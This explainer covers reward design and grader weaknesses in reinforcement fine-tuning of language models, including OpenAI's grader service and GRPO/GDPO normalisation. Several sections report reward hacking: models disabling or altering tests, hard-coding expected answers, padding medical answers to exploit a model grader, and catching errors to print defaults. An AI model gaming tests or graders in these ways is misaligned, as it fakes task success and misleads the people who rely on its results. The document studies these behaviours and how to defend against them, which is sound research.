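Other models began to tamper after being trained on a few examples. Khalifa and colleagues first trained them on nearly 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally altered the tests when it couldn't solve a problem. The researchers kept every solution that passed the tests, a common way to filter training data, so the solutions with altered tests stayed in, though they made up only 1.2% of the data. Two of the six models that had previously behaved well, again both Qwen, then learned to tamper during reinforcement learning. One tampered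 in over 96% of its responses in the final evaluation, and its true accuracy collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples and almost never tampered.

The same grading error therefore let bad examples into the training data and then rewarded the policy for copying them. The examples also influenced the method. The model with the 96% rate disabled the tests, as the examples had shown, and left the target alone.

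The behavior also carried over to HumanEval problems, where the models could see some of the tests but not alter them. Among one model's programs that passed the visible tests, a language-model judge classified 3% as cheating before training and 38% after. Most of the cheating programs hard-coded the expected answers. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

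### Protecting the tests

Chen and colleagues' sandbox protects the computer from the program, but the grader also has to be protected from the policy. In Countdown-Code, the grader could take only the arithmetic expression from the policy's files and check it against its own copies of the problem and the tests, which would close the loophole completely. This is harder with repository repairs because the policy has to edit many files, and a good repair may include new tests. The grader can still restore the official tests before running them.

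If the environment must leave its tests exposed, the grader can compare the files before and after the attempt and reduce the reward if the policy changed any that were off limits. When Khalifa and colleagues tried this with the model that had tampered most, tampering fell below 20% of responses and true accuracy continued to improve. Prompt instructions that forbade tampering suppressed it faster, but the strictest version also drove true accuracy to zero. Removing the bad examples before reinforcement learning began worked best. Tampering then stayed near zero, and the policy solved about 78% of the problems.

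That remedy requires a reliable way to recognise the bad examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with a set of example solutions, 10% of which involved cheating, and didn't remove the bad ones. It combined the test result with a second reward, learned from the examples, for responses that resembled those examples. This nearly matched training on the true reward, with very little cheating. The method depends on most of the examples being honest, and its developers don't claim that it would always prevent cheating.

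Hidden tests guard against programs that just store the expected answers. If the prompt shows three tests and the grader runs others, storing the answers to those three earns no reward. The policy must not be able to open any file that contains the hidden tests, and the tests need to vary enough that a program can't pass them without doing the task.

### Testing the grader before training

Developers can look for these faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, in which programmers feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail. The method generates responses whose correctness is known and grades each one with both the proposed grader and a stricter one. Any wrong response that only the proposed grader accepts shows developers what to repair.

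Ray started with a deliberately weak grader that ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that printed the expected answer without returning it. This grader accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, which included some that stored the test answers and others that failed on unusual inputs. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced the number accepted to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

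The zero result applies only to those 100 programs, which Ray had designed around faults that the stricter grader could catch. Ray also didn't train a language model, so the experiment can't show which faults a real policy would discover. Still, fuzzing takes little compute and catches simple mistakes that could ruin an expensive training run.

Zhang's audit complements it by using programs from the model about to be trained. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and recorded how often those that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. This failure rate predicted where false rewards would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of these disputed rewards. But 16 samples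 weren't enough to find every weak set of tests, and 74 problems that had looked clean produced disputed rewards during training.

Tests written to strengthen a grader can themselves be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote for the R2E-Gym and SWE-bench Verified audit were defective and rejected the reference solution. The audit therefore ran each new test against that solution before accepting it, and repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks at a total cost of $3.60. This check catches tests that are plainly wrong, but it can't detect a test that is too narrow, such as one that requires the reference solution's own function names, because the reference solution will always pass it.

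## OpenAI's grader interface for reinforcement fine-tuning

The graders described so far came from researchers and AI companies training their own models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a service that let customers write a grader and have OpenAI train one of its reasoning models against it. The service began as a research preview, which OpenAI demonstrated with o1-mini. By May 2025, customers could use it to train o4-mini, a newer small reasoning model. OpenAI began to wind the service down a year later.

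A customer supplied training prompts, a separate set of validation prompts and a grader. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with the grader and updated the model using a policy-gradient method, a family that includes GRPO. OpenAI advised customers to start with a few dozen to a few hundred examples. It also warned that training wouldn't help a model that always got the lowest or the highest possible score.

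### Passing the response to the grader

Customers described a grader in JSON, a text format for structured data, and used double curly braces to mark where the platform should insert text. OpenAI's *Graders* defines two sources for that text. `item` holds the fields of the current row of the dataset, such as the reference answer, and `sample` holds the model's output. A row and a simple grader for it could look like this:

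```
row:     { "messages": [ ... ], "reference_answer": "gout" }

grader:  { "type": "string_check",
           "name": "diagnosis",
           "operation": "eq",
           "input": "{{ sample.output_text }}",
           "reference": "{{ item.reference_answer }}" }
```

For each response, the platform replaced the first template with the response's text and the second with "gout", and compared the two. The response "gout" scored 1, but "Gout" scored 0 because `eq` is case-sensitive. If the customer had requested JSON output, a template could pick out a single field, such as `sample.output_json.email`. Another variable held the model's tool calls, so a grader could check whether the model had used the right tool.

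### Five types of grader

| Type | What it did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Tested whether the text equalled, differed from or contained the reference | 0 or 1 |
| Text similarity | Measured how closely the text resembled the reference | 0 to 1 |
| Score model | Asked a language model for a score | A number within a range the customer set |
| Python | Ran a function the customer wrote | The number the function returned |
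| Combined | Applied a formula to the scores of other graders | The result of the formula |

The "contains" versions of the string check accepted more responses than `eq`, but were also easier to exploit. If the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "needs review", a response that lists all three always contains the reference answer.

The text similarity grader offered several measures, including fuzzy string matching from the open-source library RapidFuzz. Others, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that two texts share. OpenAI suggested these graders for open-ended responses, where an expert's reference answer might be a paragraph long. Because they measure wording, they can give a high score to an answer that contradicts the reference. "The scan shows a fracture" and "The scan shows no fracture", for example, differ by one word. Chen and colleagues had found the same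 problem when they compared programs with reference solutions.

A score model grader sent the customer's prompt to one of nine OpenAI models, which returned a number and a list of reasoning steps. OpenAI said the steps gave the model room to think about the score, but in the format it published, the number comes before the steps. A model that filled in the fields in that order would give a score before writing any reasons, unless it was a reasoning model that had already thought about the answer.

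A Python grader was a function called `grade` that took the `sample` and the `item` and returned a number. It could use at most two minutes of run time, two gigabytes of memory and two processor cores. It had no network access, so it couldn't look up a fact in a company's database or call a language model. The platform supplied RDKit, a chemistry library, and SymPy, which customers could use to build mathematical checkers like those described earlier.

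### When the grader failed

The platform gave a score of 0 if a Python grader crashed or returned something other than a valid number, or if a score model returned no number. It changed any score outside the customer's range to the nearest limit of that range. One of OpenAI's sample instructions tells the score model to return −1 if a response fails a condition. With a range of 0 to 1, that response would score 0, the same as any other bad answer.

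The optimiser treats a zero from a broken grader the same as a zero for a wrong answer. Suppose the reference is 1000 and the customer's function converts the response with Python's `float()`. This conversion fails on "1,000", so the correct response scores 0, and over many updates the policy learns to leave out the comma. That habit is harmless, but a function that crashed on every negative number would do more damage, because every correct negative answer would score 0.

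Customers could see such failures in the training logs. For each grader, OpenAI separately counted unparsable responses, templates that pointed to a missing field, crashes in Python graders and failures of its own servers. It said a small share of unparsable responses was normal early in training. If a Python grader crashed too often, the platform stopped the job and showed the customer some of the error messages.

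### Averaging a name and an email address

OpenAI illustrates the combined grader with a model that extracts a person's name and email address. In shortened form, the grader is:

```
name  = text_similarity( {{sample.output_json.name}},  {{item.name}},  fuzzy_match )
email = string_check(    {{sample.output_json.email}}, {{item.email}}, eq )

score = (name + email) / 2
```

The name grader tolerates small spelling mistakes, while the email address has to be exactly right. If the reference is John Doe with the address john.doe@gmail.com, two imperfect responses score as follows:

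| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Jon Doe | John Doe |
| Email | john.doe@gmail.com | john.doe@gmail.co |
| Name score | 0.93 | 1 |
| Email score | 1 | 0 |
| Combined score | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The name's similarity score is 0.93 if the grader uses RapidFuzz's basic ratio, which is twice the number of characters that match in order, divided by the combined length of the two strings (2 × 7 / 15). OpenAI's example also sets a pass mark of 0.9 for the name, but its explanation of the result uses the raw similarity score, so the pass mark doesn't seem to affect the reward.

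A response with the right address scores at least 0.5, and one with a wrong address scores at most 0.5. The second response would send the message to the wrong place and still scores 0.5. An average like this can mislead training when one part is much easier than the other. The customer could have used a stricter formula, such as multiplying the two scores, which gives 0.93 for the first response and 0 for the second. Formulas could use arithmetic, powers, and functions such as the minimum, the square root and rounding down, but one combined grader couldn't contain another.

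OpenAI's main tutorial uses a combined grader for questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether the model correctly answers "yes", "no" or "needs review", and half on GPT-4o's rating of its explanation. The same guide advises customers to make tasks hard to guess, but a three-way choice is easy to guess. A model that always answered "yes" would earn at least half the marks on every question where that was right, whatever its explanation.

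### Lambert's reading of the announcement

Nathan Lambert, one of Tülu 3's developers, wrote about the service in Interconnects soon after OpenAI announced it. He considered a basic grader that returns 0 or 1 to be ordinary evaluation practice, and the same arrangement his team had used for Tülu 3. But he expected developers to want more elaborate graders. To grade code thoroughly, he wrote, a developer would want to check whether it runs, how efficient it is and how well documented it is. Combining such checks is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward to guide learning towards the intended behaviour. Lambert called reward shaping a known "rabbit hole" and wondered whether OpenAI could teach it to a mass audience.

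According to OpenAI's documentation, training jobs and Evals, its hosted platform for testing models, used the same set of graders, with two exceptions. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meanings, worked only in evaluations, and combined graders worked only in training. The second restriction makes some sense, because a person can read separate scores for a name and an email address side by side, while an optimiser needs a single number. Each training job also automatically created an evaluation, and the platform added results to it at every validation step.

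Using the same grader for training and evaluation also had a drawback. The platform saved a copy of the model at each validation step and kept the three with the highest validation reward. If the model had learned to exploit the grader, this rule would tend to keep the copies that exploited it most successfully. The automatic evaluation used the same grader, so a customer had to read the responses to notice the problem.

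### Three graders for one medical task

Lambert's worry about reward shaping also seems to have been justified, at least in OpenAI's own demonstration, *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), where OpenAI needed three graders for one task. The model had to read a short medical case and answer a question about it with exactly one phrase, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. OpenAI took 100 training questions and 100 test questions from a public dataset and trusted its reference answers.

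The first grader only compared strings, with a fuzzy comparison of words making up 85% of the score and an exact match the other 15%. The grader gave "gallstone ileus" 0.82 against the reference "gall stone ileus", the same condition, and gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 against "pituitary adenoma", a different condition. The reward stagnated during training, and OpenAI concluded that word overlap didn't give o4-mini enough to learn from.

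For the second grader, OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 a list of points to add up:

| Comparison with the reference | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some shared wording | +0.15 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 |

Before training, OpenAI used its o3 model in place of medical experts to check whether the grader gave better answers higher scores, and revised the grader's prompt until o3 and the grader agreed. Scores then rose sharply during training, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers had not become more accurate. The policy had learned to pad them with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. For example, when the reference answer was "aspirin", it specified a dose and added nitroglycerin. The task prompt called for a single phrase, but the grader had no deduction for ignoring that instruction, and each extra term could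 earn more points. The check with o3 had used answers from the untrained model, which presumably contained much less padding.

OpenAI used the padded answers to design the third grader. GPT-4.1 now had to place each answer on one of six levels of clinical similarity, worth from 1.00 for the same concept down to 0 for an unrelated one. An unrelated answer scored 0 overall. For the other levels, the score was:

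```
score = 0.90 × clinical similarity + 0.10 × text similarity
        − 0.05 if an important adjective is missing
```

At least one of the prompt's worked examples breaks the prompt's own rule. The list of important adjectives includes "acute", but the example gives "pancreatitis" 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis", without the deduction for the missing adjective. Under the formula, the score should be 0.793. Another example gives "riboflavin deficiency" 0.825 when the reference is "riboflavin", which is too high because a vitamin deficiency is not the vitamin. The prompt also asked GPT-4.1 to calculate the text similarity, which language models can get wrong. A combined grader could have used fixed code for that calculation.

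OpenAI trained o4-mini with this grader for five passes over the data, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands Lambert had expected. Each model then answered the 100 test questions three times, and the third grader scored the answers. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | First run | Second run | Third run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 67.5 | 67.6 | 64.9 | 66.7 |
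| o4-mini after training | 72.1 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 71.9 |
| o3, without training | 64.9 | 67.2 | 71.4 | 67.8 |

The gain of about five points is consistent across the runs, but it is weak evidence of better medical judgement because the same grader supplied the training reward and scored the test. OpenAI calls the figures accuracy, though they are averages of partial scores. The trained model averaged 1,820 reasoning tokens per answer, up from 424, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, which costs more.

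OpenAI adds that the score from the first, string-based grader hardly improved, but its published output suggests that this score fell. The guide presents some of the trained model's individual scores as the third grader's, but the numbers fit the first grader's string formula. For example, "carotid duplex ultrasound" is listed at 0.5525 against the reference "carotid doppler", exactly the score that formula gives. If the accompanying histogram also shows string scores, exact matches in the first run fell from 24 before training to 20 after. That drop is small enough to be chance, and OpenAI noticed that some correct answers had grown longer despite the new prompt. Still, the string score is the only other measure in the guide, and it doesn't support the gain.

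OpenAI also noticed that o3 and the trained model sometimes scored zero on the same questions, and took this as a sign that the reference answers were wrong. It recommended having an expert correct them before paying for more training.

### How OpenAI advised customers to catch grader hacking

OpenAI also calls reward hacking "grader hacking". It tests for this mainly by comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, which serve as an oracle reward. The medical example had no expert scores, and OpenAI told readers that a real project would need them.

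OpenAI also suggested that customers test a model grader before training by collecting answers that experts had already ranked, checking that the grader put them in the same order, and adding new cases as they found failures. In the medical example, the second grader passed a similar check but failed after the policy changed, so checking once is not enough. The guide therefore also recommends doing a small trial run and continually reading the model's outputs.

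Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the manual for a nearly identical service, advises customers to watch the average rewards on training and validation data, and says a large gap between them may indicate reward hacking. This check can catch a policy that has memorised its training questions. It would probably miss the padding, which works just as well on new questions scored by the same grader.

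OpenAI wrote that it intended to make grader hacking easier to detect during training. The same page now has a notice that OpenAI is retiring graders and the services that use them.

### The shutdown

OpenAI's *Deprecations* records the closure in three announcements. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would switch off o4-mini, including customers' fine-tuned versions, in October. On 7 May it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers could start new jobs until January 2027. On 3 June it announced the end of Evals. By 1 December 2026, the schedule stood as follows:

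| Scheduled date | What was due to end | Did the date hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions | Apparently yes |
| 31 October 2026 | Changes to existing evaluations | Yes |
| 30 November 2026 | The Evals platform | Unconfirmed |
| 6 January 2027 | New fine-tuning jobs | Not yet due |

The evidence for the October shutdown is indirect. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a how-to article, states that o4-mini went offline on 23 October. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported that on the same day OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1, which were part of the same announcement. By November, OpenAI had removed o4-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The list marked Evals as read-only and kept the dates of 30 November and 6 January. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) repeated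 the November date the day before it, but Gonzales's *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (2026), written the day after, still described the closure only as scheduled.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, the October date probably mattered more than the January one. The guide listed o4-mini as the only model customers could train this way, so its removal left them with nothing to train unless OpenAI added another model without announcing it. Customers also lost their existing fine-tuned models, because OpenAI runs a fine-tuned model only as long as its base model. If the October date held for both training and existing models, the service lasted about 17 months after its wider release. One customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned model would then be wasted.

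All nine models that customers could use in a score model grader also have shutdown dates, none later than 14 January 2027. They include GPT-4.1, which graded the medical answers. Repeating that experiment will soon require a different model as the grader, and the scores might not be comparable. OpenAI recommends moving evaluations to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool, but OpenAI's list of closures includes no replacement for graders used in training.

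### Microsoft's version

According to its June 2026 documentation, Microsoft Foundry still let customers write graders in almost the same format as OpenAI's. Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini to all customers and for GPT-5 by invitation. It had the same five types of grader, with the same templates and arithmetic for combining scores, and created an evaluation for each training job. It offered fewer models as judges, only GPT-4o and o3-mini. The service paused a job once training and grading had cost $5,000, but set no further limit if the customer resumed it.

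Microsoft was also testing an endpoint grader, which OpenAI's documentation doesn't include. It sends each response to a server that the customer runs, and the server returns the score. The customer can write the grader in any programming language and use data that a Python grader without network access can't reach. In June 2026 the endpoint grader was still in private preview, and Microsoft had not published its interface.

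## Partial credit and combined scores

OpenAI advised users of its graders to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that rises gradually as answers improve helps the optimiser find useful changes. Most of the rule-based checkers described so far return only 0 or 1, and some developers have deliberately kept theirs that way. Two projects that trained models to write programs, three years apart, made opposite choices about this.

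### Four rewards or one

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained Salesforce's 770-million-parameter CodeT5 model on APPS, a collection of competition-style programming problems. Each program the model wrote received one of four rewards, depending on how far it got. In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues at the Agentica project and Together AI released DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with only two possible rewards.

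| What the program does | CodeRL's reward | DeepCoder's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to compile | −1.0 | 0 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 | 0 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 | 0 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 | 1 |

CodeRL then subtracts the reward of a baseline program, the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. If the baseline doesn't compile, a sampled program that runs but fails a test gets −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. If the baseline passes every test, the same program gets −1.3. Le and colleagues wanted the model to explore imperfect programs as long as they beat the baseline. When they left out the subtraction, training penalised every wrong program, and the share of test problems the model solved with a single program fell from 2.20% to 1.36%. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement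 Learning* (2023) later used the same four rewards.

DeepCoder's developers rejected partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking, according to Bansal (2025), in *DeepCoder-14B*. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* gives two examples: printing memorised answers to public tests, and handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem. For problems with many tests, the grader used the 15 hardest.

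Suppose a program must determine whether a route exists between two towns, and the correct answer is "no" in seven of the ten tests. A program that always prints "no" gets 0.7 from a grader that returns the share of tests passed. A serious attempt with one mistake might pass only two tests and get 0.2. DeepCoder's grader gives both programs 0, and CodeRL's gives both −0.3 because it doesn't count how many tests a program fails, so neither grader favors the program that always prints "no".

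The two projects started with models of very different ability. Before reinforcement learning, CodeT5 solved 2.00% of the APPS test problems with one program per problem. At that rate, all eight programs in a group fail about 85% of the time, so a pass/fail reward would have given the model little to learn from. DeepCoder's starting model already solved 53.0% of LiveCodeBench, a different set of programming problems, according to Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*. DeepCoder's developers also filtered some of the training problems by difficulty, which is another way to avoid groups in which every program fails.

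DeepCoder reached 60.6%, but its developers had also collected new training data and let the model write longer responses, so the gain can't be credited to the strict reward alone. CodeT5 improved only from 2.00% to 2.20% in the comparison above. Le and colleagues tested the baseline and a second network that scored individual tokens, but kept the four rewards in every version. Neither result shows which reward is better.

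Le and colleagues also found that fewer of the trained model's programs failed to compile, but more crashed. Some increase in crashes is expected, since a program has to compile before it can crash. A crash also earns a higher reward than a failure to compile.

### Which added terms are harmless

Researchers knew long before language models that extra rewards could teach an agent the wrong behavior. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which rewards can be added to any task without changing which policies are optimal.

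Their setting is an agent that moves through a series of states. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For every move from a state s to a state s′, the designer may then add:

```
F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, adding F never changes which policy is best, whatever potential the designer chooses.

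The reason is that the added rewards cancel. With γ = 1, an agent that makes three moves collects:

```
[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)
```

If the final state has a potential of zero, as is conventional, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The same cancellation works with discounting. The cyclist would lose as much reward moving away from the goal as they had gained moving towards it, so a full loop would earn nothing.

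Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Wiewiora later showed, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that for several learning algorithms, adding F has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. Good estimates can speed up learning without changing its goal.

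In reinforcement fine-tuning, the whole response usually counts as one action that leads from the prompt to the finished response, so the permitted term is −Φ(prompt). This term is the same for every response to that prompt, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. A bonus that depends on the finished response, such as one for brevity, doesn't have this form and can change which response is best.

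A combined score can favour a less accurate method even if every correct response outscores every wrong one. Suppose the policy can reason at length and be right 60% of the time, or reason briefly and be right 30% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a short response earns a bonus of 0.5. A wrong answer therefore scores at most 0.5, while a correct one scores at least 1. But the long method averages 0.6 points and the short one averages 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so training favours the short method, which is right half as often.

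Rewarding the share of tests passed can cause the same problem, although no single program can outscore one that passes them all. A method that passes every test 60% of the time and none otherwise averages 0.6, while one that always passes 70% of the tests averages 0.7 but never produces a correct program. The share of tests passed also ranks incorrect programs against each other, and that ranking determines what a policy learns before it can write a correct one.

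### When every response fails

Group normalisation makes this ranking more important than the scores suggest. Suppose a grader combines an essential check with a minor one. Four responses all fail the essential check, and the minor check gives them 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40. The mean is 0.45, and every score is 0.05 away from it, so the population standard deviation is also 0.05:

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Advantage with a pass/fail grader |
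|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −1 | 0 |

These advantages are as large as those in a group where half of the responses are correct and half are wrong. Training therefore pursues the minor check at full strength. A smaller weight doesn't help here. If the designer divides the minor score by 100, the standard deviation also shrinks by a factor of 100, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. (With the sample standard deviation, they are about +0.87 and −0.87.)

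Groups in which no attempt passes the essential check are common on hard tasks. If the policy passes that check once in a hundred attempts, about 96% of groups of four contain no success, and the minor check determines nearly all the updates. With a pass/fail grader, the policy would learn nothing from those groups. Partial credit lets it learn from them, but this helps only if doing better on the minor check brings the policy closer to passing the essential one. Compiling is a reasonable minor check for code because every correct program has to compile. Politeness is a poor one for medical diagnosis because it has nothing to do with finding the right disease.

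The effect of partial credit depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rewards. CodeRL subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so moving from a compile error to a crash gains 0.4, while moving from a failed test to a full pass gains 1.3. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would erase that difference. A group split evenly between compile errors and crashes would get advantages of −1 and +1, and so would a group split evenly between failed tests and full passes. A developer who used CodeRL's four rewards with GRPO would therefore push the model much harder towards merely avoiding compile errors than CodeRL does.

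### Adding or multiplying

A designer can keep the minor check from rewarding failures by multiplying by the essential check, an arrangement often called gating. Let both checks return 0 or 1, with the essential one worth 0.8 and the minor one worth 0.2:

```
added:  0.8 · essential + 0.2 · minor
gated:  essential · (0.8 + 0.2 · minor)
```

| Essential check | Minor check | Added | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
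| Passed | Passed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Passed | Failed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Failed | Passed | 0.2 | 0 |
| Failed | Failed | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give different scores only in the third row. With the gated formula, a response gets no credit for the minor check unless it passes the essential one, and the four failed responses from the earlier example all score 0. The policy then learns nothing from them, as with a pass/fail grader. So gating suits qualities that matter only in a correct answer, such as brevity, but doesn't help a policy that almost never succeeds.

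The 0.8 inside the brackets gives credit to a correct response that fails the minor check. If the designer multiplied the two checks together, that response would score 0, the same as a wrong one. Gating works less well if the essential check gives partial credit, because a response that earns half the essential score then gets half the bonus too. A designer can avoid this by adding the bonus only when the essential score is above a set threshold.

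### Normalising each term separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with adding scores before normalising them. Suppose a task has two pass/fail rewards and the policy writes two responses. If one response earns 0 and the other earns 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the second response earns both rewards, for a total of 2, the advantages are still −1 and +1, so GRPO reinforces it no more strongly than if it had earned only one.

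Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that reward's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Before the third step, the response that earns both rewards gets +2, and one that earns a single reward gets +1. *Decomposer* (2026), which turns music into programs, gives a related reason for using GDPO: adding the scores first can let the reward that varies most dominate the result.

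Separate normalisation can also give a trivial difference too much influence. Suppose response 3 from the earlier group passes the essential check, which is worth 1 point, and the minor scores stay the same. The table shows the advantages before GDPO's batch step, which wouldn't change their signs here:

| Response | Essential | Minor | GRPO | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, minor weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
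| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.49 | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.49 | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | +1.72 | +0.73 | +1.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.74 | −1.58 | −0.68 |

With equal weights, GDPO reinforces two responses that failed the essential check, because a gap of 0.10 on the minor check counts as much as a pass on the essential one. Giving the minor check a weight of 0.1 prevents this. The weight also works in groups where every response fails the essential check, whereas in GRPO it has no effect in such groups. The minor check then contributes +0.1 and −0.1 instead of +1 and −1, and its effect stays small after the batch step as long as other groups in the batch contain some successes. GDPO therefore gives designers more control over a minor term than GRPO does, but only if they choose the weights carefully.

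### Length penalties and format bonuses

Liu and colleagues tested these choices by training models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response within the limit earned another. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model that DeepSeek-AI had trained on R1's outputs. In the gated runs, only correct responses could earn the length point:

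| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length reward added, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Length reward added, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward gated, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length reward gated, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the added reward and GRPO, the model lost 5.2 points on the problems it had been trained to answer more briefly. Qwen3-4B fell further, from 63.7% to 54.6%. Accuracy dropped mainly on this hard exam. On the easier MATH problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%, presumably because most of them don't need a long solution.

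The training curves suggest how this happened. A smaller version of the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Staying under a word limit is much easier than solving competition problems, so the policy learned it first.

With GRPO, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. GRPO's normalisation could explain part of this, since the weight has no effect in groups where all the answers are correct or all are wrong, but it can't be the whole explanation because GDPO was almost as insensitive to the weight. Liu and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards.

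Gating worked better, especially with GDPO, which then beat the untrained model while still shortening most responses. Liu and colleagues didn't report a run trained on correctness alone, however, so the comparison with the untrained model doesn't isolate the effect of the length reward. Their 8,000-token cut-off on training responses may also have lowered accuracy on problems that need long solutions. The added and gated runs had the same cut-off, so the difference between them, 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, is better evidence about the length reward.

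Format rewards can fail in the opposite way, by having no effect. DeepSeek-R1's format reward was as large as its accuracy reward, but Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools with a correctness reward that ranged from −3 to 3 and a format reward of only 0 or 1. The averages over five runs were:

| Method | Tool-use accuracy | Responses in the correct format |
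|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model learned to use the tools nearly as well but never learned the format. This is probably because the format reward was small and mattered most in groups whose correctness scores were nearly equal. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in such groups. The same effect makes a policy optimize for a trivial check on a hard task, but here it seems to have led the model to learn a format that its developers wanted.

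Adding more terms can also make a simple reward worse. *Post-Training LLMs with Pure Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis by Pradipta, compared three rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The model scored 48.4% with a reward for accuracy and format only. It scored 22.8% and 29.9% with the two more complex designs, which included length penalties, repetition limits and incentives for reasoning. Because the thesis changed several terms at once, it can't show which of them lowered the score.

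### Partial credit on hard tasks

The evidence that partial credit helps is weaker than OpenAI's advice suggests. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) describes a system that writes a program over several attempts and is rewarded by the share of hidden tests it passes. The system gained up to 9.0 points on LiveCodeBench, but there was no matching run with a pass/fail reward, so we don't know how much partial credit contributed. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues for such rewards in general, on the grounds that a test suite already produces a separate result for each test, so a developer can get a more detailed score without a learned reward model.

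Liu and colleagues also used the share of tests passed as a reward for programming, together with a gated length reward. They then added a third reward for code that ran without errors, much like the lower steps in CodeRL. The effects on two sets of problems were:

| Problems and method | Programs with errors | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, GRPO | 14.1% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 65.6% |
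| CodeContests, GDPO | 13.2% → 2.5% | 65.8% → 65.6% |
| TACO, GRPO | 37.7% → 30.0% | 45.1% → 44.4% |
| TACO, GDPO | 36.2% → 28.0% | 48.4% → 45.1% |

The reward reliably reduced errors but didn't reliably produce better programs, since a program can avoid crashing by catching every error and printing a default answer. The last column is the same average over tests that training rewarded, so it doesn't show how many programs passed every test.

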